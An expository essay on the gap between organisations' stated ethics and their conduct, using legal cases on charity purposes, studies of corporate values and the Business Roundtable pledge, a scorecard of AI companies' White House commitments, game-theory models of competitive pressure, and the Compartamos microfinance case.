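# Stated Ethics and Actual Behaviour in Organisations: How Charters Drift and What Keeps Them in Force

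## What is the gap between stated ethics and behaviour, and when is a change drift?

Most organisations of any size publish what they stand for in a document such as a mission statement, code of conduct, list of principles or safety policy. The gap between stated ethics and behaviour is the difference between these commitments and what the organisation's people do. Researchers in management, sociology and law have studied this gap for decades, mostly in charities, hospitals, banks and manufacturers. The same questions now apply to the companies that build advanced AI, several of which began with ambitious promises about safety and the public good.

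Here, a stated value is any principle, pledge or purpose an organisation has published as its own. A charter is a founding or governing statement of purpose. The legal document a company files with the state is its certificate of incorporation, which some states call the articles.

An organisation's behaviour can differ from its stated ethics without anyone lying. In 1974 the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön argued that people act on mental maps that differ from the theories they espouse. Infed's profile *Chris Argyris* explains that few people are aware of the maps they use. *Organizational Values* (Bourne and Jenkins, 2013) distinguishes four kinds of values: espoused (what management announces), attributed (what people take the organisation's values to be), shared (what members themselves hold) and aspirational (what members think the values ought to be). Gaps can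 open between any of these.

"Mission drift" is the usual name for a gap that grows over time. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it as a discontinuity that audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. This definition suits a study of reputation but works badly for a study of promises, because a company with good publicists could abandon its purpose without anyone noticing. Drift here therefore has the stricter meaning of a lasting move of behaviour, or of the text itself, away from the purpose first stated, without a justification consistent with that purpose. The last condition is the most important, and it assumes that somebody can say what the original purpose was. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz make roughly this point in their reply, *Anchors Aweigh?* (2020), where they argue that theorists need an account of "mission" before they can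 have one of "drift".

### Four kinds of gap

People often use "they broke their promise" for four different events.

Sometimes an organisation's behaviour changes while its stated ethics stay the same. The airline JetBlue kept its stated mission of "bringing humanity back to air travel" at a time when, as Grimes and colleagues retell it, the public saw it as consistently mistreating passengers. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" when this becomes a settled arrangement, in which a formal policy exists but daily work proceeds without regard to it.

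Sometimes managers rewrite a charter to fit what they are already doing. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986) concerned a Boston charity that dated from 1892 and existed to run a hospital. In May 1984 its trustees authorised the sale of the hospital to a for-profit company. In September 1985, with the case already before the courts, they added new purposes that would accommodate the sale, among them "any activity that promotes the health of the general public".

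A third possibility is that the words stay the same while their meaning changes. The political scientists Mahoney and Thelen call this conversion in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2009). Their example is the YMCA, whose new leaders turned a primarily religious mission into a broad community one as society secularised. Mahoney and Thelen argue that rules can never be precise enough for every situation, and that the people who apply a rule are often not the people who wrote it. Reinterpretation can also strengthen a commitment. The US Congress made its 1964 employment-discrimination law weak more or less by design, and officials, civil rights groups and judges then expanded it through interpretation into one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

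Sometimes an organisation revises its text for reasons the original authors would have accepted. The March of Dimes began as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a polio charity. The Salk polio vaccine, which its volunteers had helped to bring about, was licensed in April 1955, and in July 1958 the foundation's head, Basil O'Connor, announced a new mission against birth defects. The motives were probably mixed, since donations to the polio programme were shrinking. But the foundation had largely achieved its original aim, so people who had donated to beat polio had little reason to object.

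Only the fourth of these is plainly innocent, and outsiders often cannot tell it from a rewrite of convenience by reading the new text.

Mahoney and Thelen have their own fourfold scheme, which cuts the matter a little differently. Besides conversion it has displacement (new rules replace old ones), layering (new rules go on top of old ones) and "drift" in a narrow sense, where the rules stay the same, the world changes and nobody updates them. More useful than the labels is their account of which change to expect. It depends on whether defenders of the old rule can block change, and on how much discretion people have in applying the rule:

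| | Little discretion in applying the rule | Much discretion in applying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can block change | Layering | Drift (narrow sense) |
| Defenders cannot block change | Displacement | Conversion |

If that is right, when nobody can defend a charter, a vague one will usually keep its wording but lose its meaning, while a precise one is more likely to be replaced. In both cases, much depends on who has the power to say no.

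### How hard a stated value is to change

Stated values differ enormously on that score. From weakest to strongest:

| Form | Who can amend it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Slogan | Management, on any day | In practice, nobody |
| Published principle | Management, usually without a vote | Staff, customers and the press, by embarrassment; occasionally a regulator, if the statement deceives consumers |
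| Policy that the company can amend itself | The executives or board who adopted it | Mostly those same executives or directors |
| Contract | The parties, by agreement | Any party, in court |
| Certificate of incorporation | Directors and shareholders, by vote and a new filing | Shareholders, in court, within limits |
| Charitable purpose under trust law | The charity's board, often only with the consent of a court or regulator | The attorney general or charity regulator |

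The table's order is rough, since a contract with a determined counterparty may hold better than a certificate whose shareholders all want the change. But the rows above the contract differ in kind from the rest, because there the people who made the promise can release themselves from it.

The pledges that AI companies made to the White House from 2023 onwards are published principles. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found that all 16 signatories had made essentially the same commitments and that, apart from a commitment on public reporting, the public had no way to verify what any company had done. Greater public trust had been one of the three stated goals. A detailed internal policy, with thresholds and version numbers, looks much firmer, but its legal status usually places it just one row down in the table.

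The two strongest forms depend on some basic legal ideas. Fiduciary duty is the obligation to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone else. Directors of an ordinary business owe it to the corporation and its shareholders, which in practice mostly means looking after the value of the shares. A public benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, but the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires its directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate. Directors have a lot of discretion in how they do this, and only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over it.

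A nonprofit has no owners to pay. It may charge fees and run a surplus, but it must spend the money on its purpose, and its directors owe their duty to that purpose. The California Court of Appeal applied this strictly in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). A Los Angeles hospital corporation leased out its hospital in 1971 and planned to spend much of the rent, at least $800,000 a year at first, on free clinics for the poor. The attorney general objected, and the court agreed. It held that the corporation could do many things besides run a hospital, but could not stop running one and keep the assets. The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were a good idea, but they decided the case on whether the articles authorised the new purpose.

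Even charitable purposes can be changed, though. In the Hahnemann case, the court read the state's statute to let two-thirds of a charity's members amend its purposes, and it declined to confine them to the charity's "dominant" purpose. The trustees still could not spend earlier donations on a new purpose that conflicted with the terms on which donors had given. The ruling on donations rested on an unusual by-law, but the judges also warned more generally that if trustees could redirect old money simply by amending the charter, the public could never be sure what it was donating to.

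### Five questions for telling drift from honest revision

Judges, legislators and charity regulators have long dealt with changes of purpose. There is no general statutory test for drift, but five questions drawn largely from their practice work reasonably well.

A change is more likely to be drift if the organisation could have foreseen the pressure behind it when it made the promise. Trust law uses similar reasoning: under the Uniform Trust Code as enacted in Maine, a court may modify a trust because of circumstances its founder did not anticipate, and should follow the founder's probable intention where it can. The same reasoning applies to promises generally. An organisation that pledges to resist a temptation expects to face it, so the temptation's arrival can hardly excuse dropping the pledge.

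It also matters who decided on the change. A vote means less when the voters are the people the promise was supposed to restrain. At Hahnemann the amendment needed a vote of the members, but under the by-laws the members and the trustees were the same people, so the vote was not a separate check on the trustees.

One question to ask about a change is who gained from it. At Queen of Angels, the month after the lease took effect, the religious order behind the hospital claimed $16 million for the sisters' past services. The board unanimously accepted the claim and settled it by agreeing to pensions for every sister in the order over 70, whether or not she had ever worked at the hospital. The pensions would cost $309,600 in the first year. The courts rejected the arrangement. Gain is a reason to examine the rest of the change more closely, but it does not prove bad faith. The trial judge found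 this claim honest, though baseless.

Whether a change counts as drift depends partly on whether notice was given, to whom, and whether it came before or after the fact. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Attorney General Guidelines on Notice Requirements of G.L. c. 180, §8A(c)* set out what a charity must tell the state before it disposes of substantially all its assets and materially changes its work. The charity must give written notice at least thirty days ahead, and should explain how the board decided, what it is selling, at what price, to whom, and what will happen to the proceeds. Such notice gives somebody a chance to object before the change is made.

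The final question is whether the organisation replaced what it removed with something of equal force. In England and Wales, a charitable company needs the regulator's authority to change its purposes, and according to the Charity Commission's *Charitable companies objects guidance*, the Commission must consider, among other things, how similar the new purposes are to the old. The broader test also considers whether the replacement is as binding, so similar wording isn't enough. An organisation that deletes a clause from its certificate and puts the identical sentence on its website has lost nearly all of the commitment.

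An invented example shows how the questions work together. Donors open a nonprofit clinic in a mill town to treat people who cannot pay, and write that purpose into its certificate. The clinic gives 10,000 free consultations a year. In its sixth year the largest donor dies, and the board votes to open two afternoons a week to paying patients and spend the surplus on free care. The board writes to the other donors to explain. Five years later the clinic gives 4,000 free consultations and 6,000 paid ones a year, the director's salary has risen with revenue, and the clinic still promises on its website to care for those who cannot pay.

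The board's decision on the two afternoons is fairly defensible. The pressure was foreseeable, since donors die, but the board decided openly, told the people who had a stake in the decision, and tied the new money to the old purpose. The later slide is not defensible. The founders of a free clinic could easily have foreseen that paying patients would bring in more money than poor ones. Nobody voted for 6,000 paid consultations, which built up as the receptionists filled the diary week by week. The director gained, nobody told the donors, and no rule set a minimum for free care. A by-law guaranteeing 10,000 free consultations, which the board could change only with the attorney general's consent, would have set that minimum and probably prevented most of the slide.

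So far the clinic's behaviour has departed from its stated purpose, while the text has stayed the same. If the board now amends the purpose to "affordable care for the community", it is rewriting the text to fit the behaviour. If it announces that "cannot pay" always included anyone who finds medical bills a strain, it is reinterpreting the text. But if the state had begun to insure the poor, so that the same patients now had a way to pay, accepting their payments would be an honest revision, whatever the share of paid consultations.

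The answers do not add up to a score. A change made under predictable pressure can still be defensible if an independent body approved it and something equally binding replaced the old promise. If the pressure was predictable, the people who decided on the change gained from it, and nothing replaced the promise, it is hard to see how the change could be defended.

### What if the charter ought to change?

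A serious objection is that a charter that never changes may also fail its purpose. Grimes and colleagues point out that research on identity treats inconsistency as a threat to an organisation's authenticity, while research on adaptation treats it as the responsiveness organisations need to survive. They conclude that a shift away from the established image can be an advantage if the organisation handles it skilfully. Mahoney and Thelen argue that doing nothing is also a way of changing a rule. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party held on to power partly by neglecting to move parliamentary seats to the growing cities, which made the unchanged apportionment steadily less fair.

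Lawmakers accepted the objection long ago. Under the doctrine of cy pres (from the French for "as near as possible"), a court can redirect a charitable gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. The Maine Legislature's *Cy pres* provision covers purposes that have become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. In England, the Charities Act 2022 (*Purposes, powers and governing documents*) requires the Charity Commission to consider a charity's need for purposes that are "suitable and effective in the light of current social and economic circumstances".

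The five questions allow for this too, since they concern how and why a change happened and do not require the text to stay the same. They also apply to a refusal to change. Suppose the mill closes and the town's poor move across the river, where the clinic's certificate does not allow it to work. A board that stays because it likes the building, and treats fewer people each year, is moving away from the clinic's purpose as surely as one that fills its appointments with paying patients.

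The test is weakest on foreseeability. Almost any pressure looks predictable in hindsight, and founders tend to foresee a danger in general ("we will need money") but not its size. A vague purpose makes the test weaker still, because people can then argue that the founders would have approved of nearly any change. Mary Ida Converse, whose trust paid for the Hahnemann building, avoided much of this problem in 1932 by setting the terms of an acceptable change before anyone stood to gain from one. Her money was for a homeopathic hospital, but if strict homeopathy became "unwise or impracticable", the trust allowed the hospital to stay as near to it as practicable. If a hospital itself became unwise, the income could go to convalescent homes. The trust also specified who would decide.

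## How large is the gap when researchers measure it?

No study has measured the gap between stated ethics and behaviour as a single figure. Nobody can observe everything a company's people do, so researchers compare its published values with something they can count, such as employees' opinions, regulators' fines or the company's other documents. The results depend a good deal on which of these they choose. Still, in most of the large American studies, a company's published values are a very poor guide to whether it lives by them.

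### Advertised values and employees' opinions

For *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2013), Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales read the websites of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between June and October 2011. They found that 85% of the companies advertised values, and they sorted the words into nine groups. About 80% of firms advertised a value in the innovation group, a broad group that also included "excellence" and "growth", and about 70% advertised one in the integrity group.

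They also found no detectable relation between advertising integrity and a firm's profitability, its stock market valuation or how often it faced class actions. Firms that advertised integrity did have higher customer satisfaction, possibly because values pages are written partly for customers.

The economists gauged how managers actually behave using surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers. The data covered 679 for-profit firms and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated two statements from 1 ("almost always untrue") to 5 ("almost always true"). One was "Management's actions match its words", and the other was that managers do business honestly and ethically.

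People who like their jobs tend to rate everything about them highly, so a high score for integrity may just reflect high pay. The economists tried to remove this "halo effect" by controlling for answers to a statement that should have little to do with integrity. They tried two such statements, one about physical safety at work and one about being able to be oneself there. With the safety control, a firm that scored one standard deviation higher on matching actions to words had a market valuation, relative to its assets, 0.19 standard deviations higher. With the other control, the figure was 0.47. The link is positive in both cases, but its size is quite uncertain. Causation may also run the other way, since a firm that is doing well can more easily keep its word.

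Economists found that publicly traded firms scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. They also hoped to see whether a firm's integrity score falls when it goes public, but only two firms had ratings from before and after. One firm's score fell sharply and the other's rose slightly.

The 2013 paper compares advertised values with performance and, separately, employees' ratings with performance, so it doesn't quite test whether firms that advertise integrity have more of it than others. A preliminary draft, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales's *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), makes that comparison directly. It reports that the values on company websites were uncorrelated with those that employees, and even managers, held.

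Sull, Turconi and Sull made a similar comparison on a larger scale in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020. They compared the official values of 444 large organisations with reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers anonymously. The full collection held more than 1.2 million reviews.

Because some companies list many values, the researchers gave each value more weight when a company listed fewer. Innovation got a weight of 25% at Charles Schwab, which listed four values, and 5% at Quicken Loans, which listed 19. The researchers ranked companies within their industries by this weight, then ranked them again by how positively employees talked about the same value. If half the reviews that mentioned integrity at a company were positive about it, the company scored 50% for integrity.

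Across nine common values, the two rankings were almost unrelated. For collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity, the correlation was slightly negative. The article's summary of "no correlation" is a little too strong, because its footnotes show statistically significant but very weak positive correlations for agility, innovation and respect.

A correlation near zero means that a job applicant or investor who reads a company's values page learns almost nothing about how the company compares with its rivals, which is a failure if the page is meant to tell them. The correlation can be zero even if every company is honest, for example if employees speak well of integrity in 60% of reviews both at companies that list it as a value and at companies that don't. People who write Glassdoor reviews also choose to do so, and may be angrier or happier than their colleagues.

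*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a 2010 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, David Harrison and Linda Treviño, examined why people make unethical choices at work. After accounting for other features of the workplace, it found that having a code of conduct made no detectable difference to unethical choices, even though codes are more specific than lists of values. Enforcing the code was associated with fewer unethical choices. Much of the underlying research relied on what people said they had done or would do, so these results are more about reported choices than observed ones. They are consistent with the surveys above, in which employees' view of managers' conduct mattered and the text on the website mostly did not.

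### What the Business Roundtable's signatories did next

A dated public pledge with a list of signatories gives researchers a cleaner test. On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large US companies, published a "Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation". The group had held since 1997 that companies exist principally to serve their shareholders. In the new statement, 181 chief executives committed to "deliver value" to all stakeholders, including employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders.

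Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared the legal records of 141 publicly traded signatories with those of 3,961 other listed firms. They used Violation Tracker, a database of penalties over $5,000 that US federal agencies have imposed. Because signatories are unusually big, the researchers weighted the other firms to match them as a group on size, profitability, growth, debt and several other measures.

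The signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their matched peers to have a violation of any kind in a given year, 14.3 points more likely to have broken a labour law, and 10.8 points more likely to have broken an environmental one. About 54% of the weighted sample had at least one violation in a year. The signatories' carbon emissions were no better than their peers' and were worse on some measures.

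A pledge may be a promise to improve, and a company with a bad record has the most room to do so. Raghunandan and Rajgopal tested whether the companies that pledged had improved by comparing 2018 with 2020, and found no improvement relative to peers. Because the pandemic made 2020 unusual, they also compared 2017–18 with 2020–21 and got the same result. Two years is a short time to reform a large company, and penalties reflect only the violations inspectors caught. A firm with many factories also gives inspectors more to find, and matching on size may not fully correct for that. A dramatic change would still have been visible despite these limitations.

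Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, asked whether the signatories thought they had promised anything. They reasoned that if the pledge was serious, it should appear in the documents that guide directors. They collected more than 600 corporate documents from 128 public companies and followed the companies for two years.

The pledge mostly didn't change how the companies were governed. Many updated their governance guidelines in those two years, and most of the updated versions reaffirmed that shareholders come first. Only one company's bylaws made any relevant mention of stakeholders. Directors' pay continued to depend on the share price and not on any measure of how employees or communities were faring. Perhaps the most telling evidence came from shareholders who filed proposals asking 26 of the companies how they would carry out the pledge.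 All 26 opposed the proposals. Most stated outright that signing required no changes, and none accepted that it did.

A company might say this because it believes it already treats everyone well. That is a fair reply to Bebchuk and Tallarita alone, since they studied documents and not conduct, but the record of fines counts against it. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also cite earlier work by Bebchuk and Tallarita, which found that hardly any of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing. Executives who intend to change a company's purpose usually consult the board first.

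Some researchers dispute that the statement was empty. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* reports that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that they had better environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from the ratings firm Refinitiv.

So the same companies look better than their peers on one measure and worse on another. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found the high ESG scores, and they explain them with their earlier research, in which such scores tracked how much a company voluntarily disclosed about ESG and were unrelated to its violations or emissions. If they are right, a company can raise its score by publishing more. The exits from Russia are harder to dismiss, because leaving a country is conduct and often costs money. But the difference in exits was small, and the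 statement did not mention the issue. It did mention the treatment of employees and the environment, and the fines seem to be the better evidence on those.

### Scoring AI companies on their White House commitments

Scorecards of AI companies have the same disclosure problem. The most detailed, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025), covers the 16 companies that signed the eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, share information about risks, secure model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and help with society's greatest challenges.

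None of the eight commitments included a definition of success, so the researchers had to write one. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase from the original text. Public reporting became seven indicators, and rewarding outside reports became two. They wrote criteria for each indicator and refined them as they went. For example, a company could not earn the point for external testing with a programme that pays for bug reports, because the commitment specified a structured exercise with independent experts.

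They then gathered evidence only from what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024, ignoring leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because every company controls its own score.

Two researchers independently marked each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so the marks depended a fair amount on judgement.

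A company's score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which signed about a year after the first group, met four (13.3%). The mean was 53%. Every indicator counts equally, so commitments with more indicators carry more weight, and public reporting counts more than three times as much as rewarding outside reports. Weighting the eight commitments equally lowers the mean to 49%.

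The commitment to secure model weights, for example, became three indicators. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them has the model. The indicators are whether the company protects the weights specifically, beyond ordinary cloud security, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats that covers its AI, and whether it limits access to the weights to staff who need it.

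Anthropic had described security controls aimed at its weights, including a rule that two people must approve certain actions, so it got the first point. Its safety framework mentioned an insider risk programme, which earned the second. It also described tools for managing access, but did not specifically say that they restricted access to weights, so it missed the third. Two out of three is 67%. The whole column looks like this:

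| Company | Protects weights | Insider-threat programme | Limits access to weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Palantir | By default | By default | By default | 100% |
| The other ten | No | No | No | 0% |

The study's abstract gives an average of 17% for this commitment, with 11 companies at zero. The table above gives 11 out of a possible 48 points, or 23%, with ten companies at zero. Both sets of figures appear in the study, and they differ because of Palantir's score. The researchers judged that Palantir did not develop frontier models, so they gave it all three points because the commitment did not really apply. Without those points, the total is 8 out of 48, or 17%.

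Whichever figure one uses, it is the worst result of the eight. But the scores depend on what companies say publicly. Google almost certainly protects its weights somehow, but it got no point because the researchers found no public statement that met their criteria. Meta scored zero, but the researchers scored it on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone could download, so there was little sense in guarding them. (Meta presumably also had unreleased models, which the commitment did cover.) The researchers acknowledge that a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about its defences. They reply that each of the three indicators was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

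### What the scores leave out

The largest weakness is that the choice of evidence makes the scores mostly a measure of disclosure. A company gets a zero if it does the right thing without saying so, but it can get the point by describing a good policy that it neglects. The researchers are open about this, but readers of a league table will naturally take 83% to mean that OpenAI kept 83% of its promises, which nobody outside the company could know.

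Companies also got some points by default. Marking AI-generated content had the highest average, at 92%, and 14 companies got full marks, but eight of them did so because they didn't make image or audio models. If we remove these default points, and Palantir's three, from both the tally and the total, the companies together met about 50% of the indicators that applied to them. The change is small overall but large for particular companies, such as Palantir, which falls from 47% to 30%.

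Vague promises are easier to get credit for than precise ones, and may be easier to keep. Eleven companies got the point for "protecting children". Meta got it for partnering with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps and did not subtract for contrary ones. One part of the commitment on testing listed the dangers to cover, from biological weapons to models that copy themselves, and only OpenAI and Anthropic met it.

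Vagueness doesn't always help the company, however, because whoever scores a vague promise decides what it means. The promise of "empowering trust and safety teams" is just as vague, but the researchers required evidence that a named team had enough resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection passed.

A company can also avoid breaking promises by not making any. The French developer Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI did not sign the White House commitments, so they have no score. Both signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a similar set of pledges that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The Chinese developer DeepSeek signed neither. Any scorecard of kept promises will leave out such companies or make them look better than they should, while Apple, which signed the White House commitments, gets 13%.

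The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, avoids this in its AI Safety Index by grading companies against a common standard, whether or not they have promised anything. A panel of experts awards the grades, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. The December 2025 edition covered eight companies, including DeepSeek, and the best overall grade was a C+. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers preparation for controlling systems far more capable than today's. The index is useful for comparing safety efforts, but it doesn't measure whether companies keep their promises, and a company that breaks several can still get a decent grade.

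Finally, a company may keep a promise without having changed its behaviour. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, but they also do this to advertise the models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The researchers think the early signatories, at least, are more likely to have scored higher because their business practices already fitted the text than because they took the commitments more seriously. There are no scores from before July 2023, so it is impossible to tell which explanation is right.

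### What a better measure would need

Much of the problem with scoring would have to be fixed when the commitments are written. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* recommends that each commitment state a specific goal and the evidence that would show it had been met. It also recommends fitting commitments to what each company does, so that researchers would not have to give points for watermarking to companies that don't generate images.

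The evidence should come at least partly from people the company doesn't control. Raghunandan and Rajgopal could use regulators' penalties because labour and environmental agencies have inspected American workplaces for decades. For AI companies, the nearest equivalents would be an auditor's check of who can access a model's weights, or tests that outsiders run on a model before its release. Asking employees whether they agree with a statement like "Management's actions match its words" would also help, and would cost little.

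A good measure would also have to compare signatories with similar non-signatories, both before the pledge and a few years after it. The Business Roundtable research did this. No scorecard of AI companies has done it for the White House commitments, and it is probably too late to record what the companies were doing before 2023.

The percentage of promises a company keeps doesn't show how many it made or what it lost by keeping them. Suppose one company makes ten promises and keeps seven, including an expensive one to delay a product until it passes a safety test. A second company makes one promise, to publish a blog post about safety, and keeps it. The second company scores higher, 100% to 70%. A more informative report would separate how much each company promised from how much it kept, and would focus on occasions when keeping a promise meant losing money or time. Those occasions are rare,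 so the result would be more like a set of case histories than a ranking.

Companies can also change the text they are measured against. If a company weakens a promise in March and meets the weaker version in June, anyone who reads only the current document will give it full marks. Scorers would need to keep every dated version, mark conduct against both the first and the latest, and record who approved each change and the reason they gave.

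## How do money and competition pull an organisation away from its charter?

Organisations need money, staff and permission to operate, and most of these come from outsiders who want something in return. In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Pfeffer and Salancik argue that whoever supplies what an organisation cannot do without gains influence over what it does, a theory called resource dependence. The influence is greater when the organisation's need is greater and it has fewer other sources. A charity that gets 80% of its income from one foundation will listen to that foundation much more closely than a charity with 8,000 small donors listens to any one of them.

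Stated this loosely, resource dependence theory fits almost anything. In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) address the complaint, citing Pfeffer himself, that the theory had become little more than an appealing metaphor. Testing it requires tracing a particular need for money to a particular decision.

A typical path starts with a charity that wants to serve more people than its donations allow. It looks for investors, who want a return and a way to get their money out. A nonprofit can't sell shares, so the charity sets up a company that can. The investors ask for seats on the board, which hires the executives and decides what to pay them for. Managers then face hundreds of small choices, such as where to open the next branch, in which the profitable option differs slightly from the charitable one, and they choose the profitable one a little more often than before.

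A company that will need more money next year has a reason to avoid decisions that would put investors off. It can therefore drift from its charter without anyone telling it to, and perhaps without investors even complaining. AI developers with very large computing bills are almost always in this position, which is why OpenAI's funding terms matter so much in its history.

### A condition for keeping a promise

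A simple condition describes when an organisation that weighs costs and benefits will keep a promise:

cost of keeping it < penalty for breaking it + value placed on what keeping it achieves

The penalty covers fines, lost customers, resignations and embarrassment, scaled down by the chance that nobody notices. The last term is what the organisation would pay for the promised result even if no one were watching.

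An imaginary company promises to hold back each year's new product until outsiders have tested it. In this illustration, the delay costs the company 5% of a year's revenue. Breaking the promise would cost it $20 million, and its directors would pay $10 million a year for the safety the tests provide. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Year | Revenue | Cost of the delay | Penalty plus value | Keeps the promise? |
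|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $5 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 3 | $400 million | $20 million | $30 million | Yes |
| 5 | $800 million | $40 million | $30 million | No |

The promise fails once revenue passes $600 million. The directors care about safety just as much in year 5 as they did in year 1, so an employee looking for the moment when management lost its principles won't find one.

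The example depends on the right-hand side staying fixed, which it might not. If the penalty were 4% of revenue, the promise would last until revenue reached $1 billion, and at 5% or more it would hold at any size. A company with eight times the revenue also probably has many more customers to protect, so directors who cared about each customer would value the tests more every year. A fixed value describes directors who have a budget for doing the right thing and don't increase it as the company grows.

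### What a rival changes

Competition can weaken an organisation's reasons for keeping a promise to test its products before selling them. Delaying a product costs more when there are rivals, because customers may buy from them in the meantime. Testing can also protect fewer people, since customers who don't want to wait may buy an untested product elsewhere.

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to test a product first or release it at once. The numbers are again illustrative, with A's payoff first:

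| | B tests | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases at once | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A expects B to test, A does best by testing too (4 against 3). If A expects B to release, A does best by releasing (2 against 0). Both companies prefer that both test, but A needs to be confident enough that B will. If *p* is the chance that B tests, then testing is worth 4*p* to A on average and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so testing is the better choice only when *p* is above two thirds.

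Now suppose A is far ahead. B has nothing comparable to release, so A loses little by testing alone, and its payoff from testing alone is 2 instead of 0. Testing is then at least as good as releasing whatever B does, and A can safely make a unilateral commitment (a promise that does not depend on what competitors do). As B catches up, that payoff falls to 1, and testing is the better choice only if A thinks B is more likely than not to test. When the payoff reaches 0, the required probability is back to two thirds, so the commitment has weakened even though A's goals have not changed.

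If releasing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, each company would do better by releasing, no matter what the other did. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Assurances from B would no longer help, and the two companies would need an outsider to penalise whichever released early. It is often hard to tell from outside which of the two situations an industry is in, and a company that wants to get out of a promise has a reason to claim it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

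### "Others would do it anyway"

People who break a promise under competitive pressure often say that someone else would have done it anyway. Anthropic's argument for changing its safety policy was partly about competitors, and arms dealers and tobacco companies could say something similar. The claim is sometimes true, and it is most plausible when rivals already have an equivalent product and can supply more of it, and customers can switch easily.

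The claim that rivals would do the same thing anyway is about quantities. Suppose a company stops selling 1,000 units of something harmful. If its rivals then sell 900 more, its restraint prevented little harm, but if they sell 200 more, it prevented most of it. Delay also counts, because a rival that needs another year to catch up would not have done the same thing during that year. The claim can also be self-fulfilling. Ten companies can each justify selling by saying that the other nine would, and each will be right only because the others reason the same way.

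Several kinds of evidence can help show whether competition forced a company to abandon a promise or was only an excuse. One is whether managers investigated what rivals could do before they decided, or assembled the case afterwards. A company that wants to restrain itself but fears being undercut should also offer to hold back if its rivals do, and should welcome a rule that binds everyone. If it lobbies against that rule, competition was probably not its main problem. Competition also justifies only as much as is needed to keep up, so a company that goes further than its rivals, or was leading them all along, has a weak case. If the rivals later restrain themselves, the company should reinstate its promise.

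Even when the claim is true, it doesn't fully rebut the charge of drift, because competition is about the most foreseeable pressure a company can face.

### Compartamos

Microfinance lenders make very small loans to poor people who have no collateral. They are a good test case because many began as charities and then looked for commercial money to grow.

The Mexican lender Compartamos started in 1990 as a nongovernmental organisation funded by grants, some of them from the development group CGAP. According to CGAP (2007), the organisation and other investors created a regulated, for-profit finance company to obtain commercial funds and grow faster. Rosenberg (2010), a consultant to CGAP, thinks the trouble began with this change. Compartamos needed a licence to expand, which led it into private ownership, and profits that had gone into development started going to private owners.

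By the end of 2006 the company had 616,000 borrowers, a tenfold increase, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Microloan Sharks*. On 20 April 2007 its owners sold about 30% of their shares to the public. Buyers asked for 13 times as many shares as were on sale, and the price rose 22% on the first day. The original investors had put in $6 million and received $450 million for the shares they sold. The whole company was now worth more than $1.5 billion, a return equivalent to doubling their money every year for eight years.

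The money came from borrowers who were paying more than 100% interest a year, according to *Outsize Returns From Investing in Microfinance* (Salmon, 2007). The shares sold at 27 times earnings, so a value of $1.5 billion implies annual profits of around $56 million, or about $90 per borrower.

Most of the money from the offering probably went to bodies with a public purpose, although critics sometimes describe it as a fortune for a handful of people. *What Would Leland Stanford Do?* (2007) lists three such bodies, which together owned 67.9% of the shares: the founding organisation (39.2%), a fund of the American nonprofit ACCION (18.1%), and the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group (10.6%). Directors and managers owned 23.7%, and other private Mexican investors owned most of the rest. If everyone sold in proportion, the three bodies received roughly $305 million,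 and private individuals and investors received roughly $145 million.

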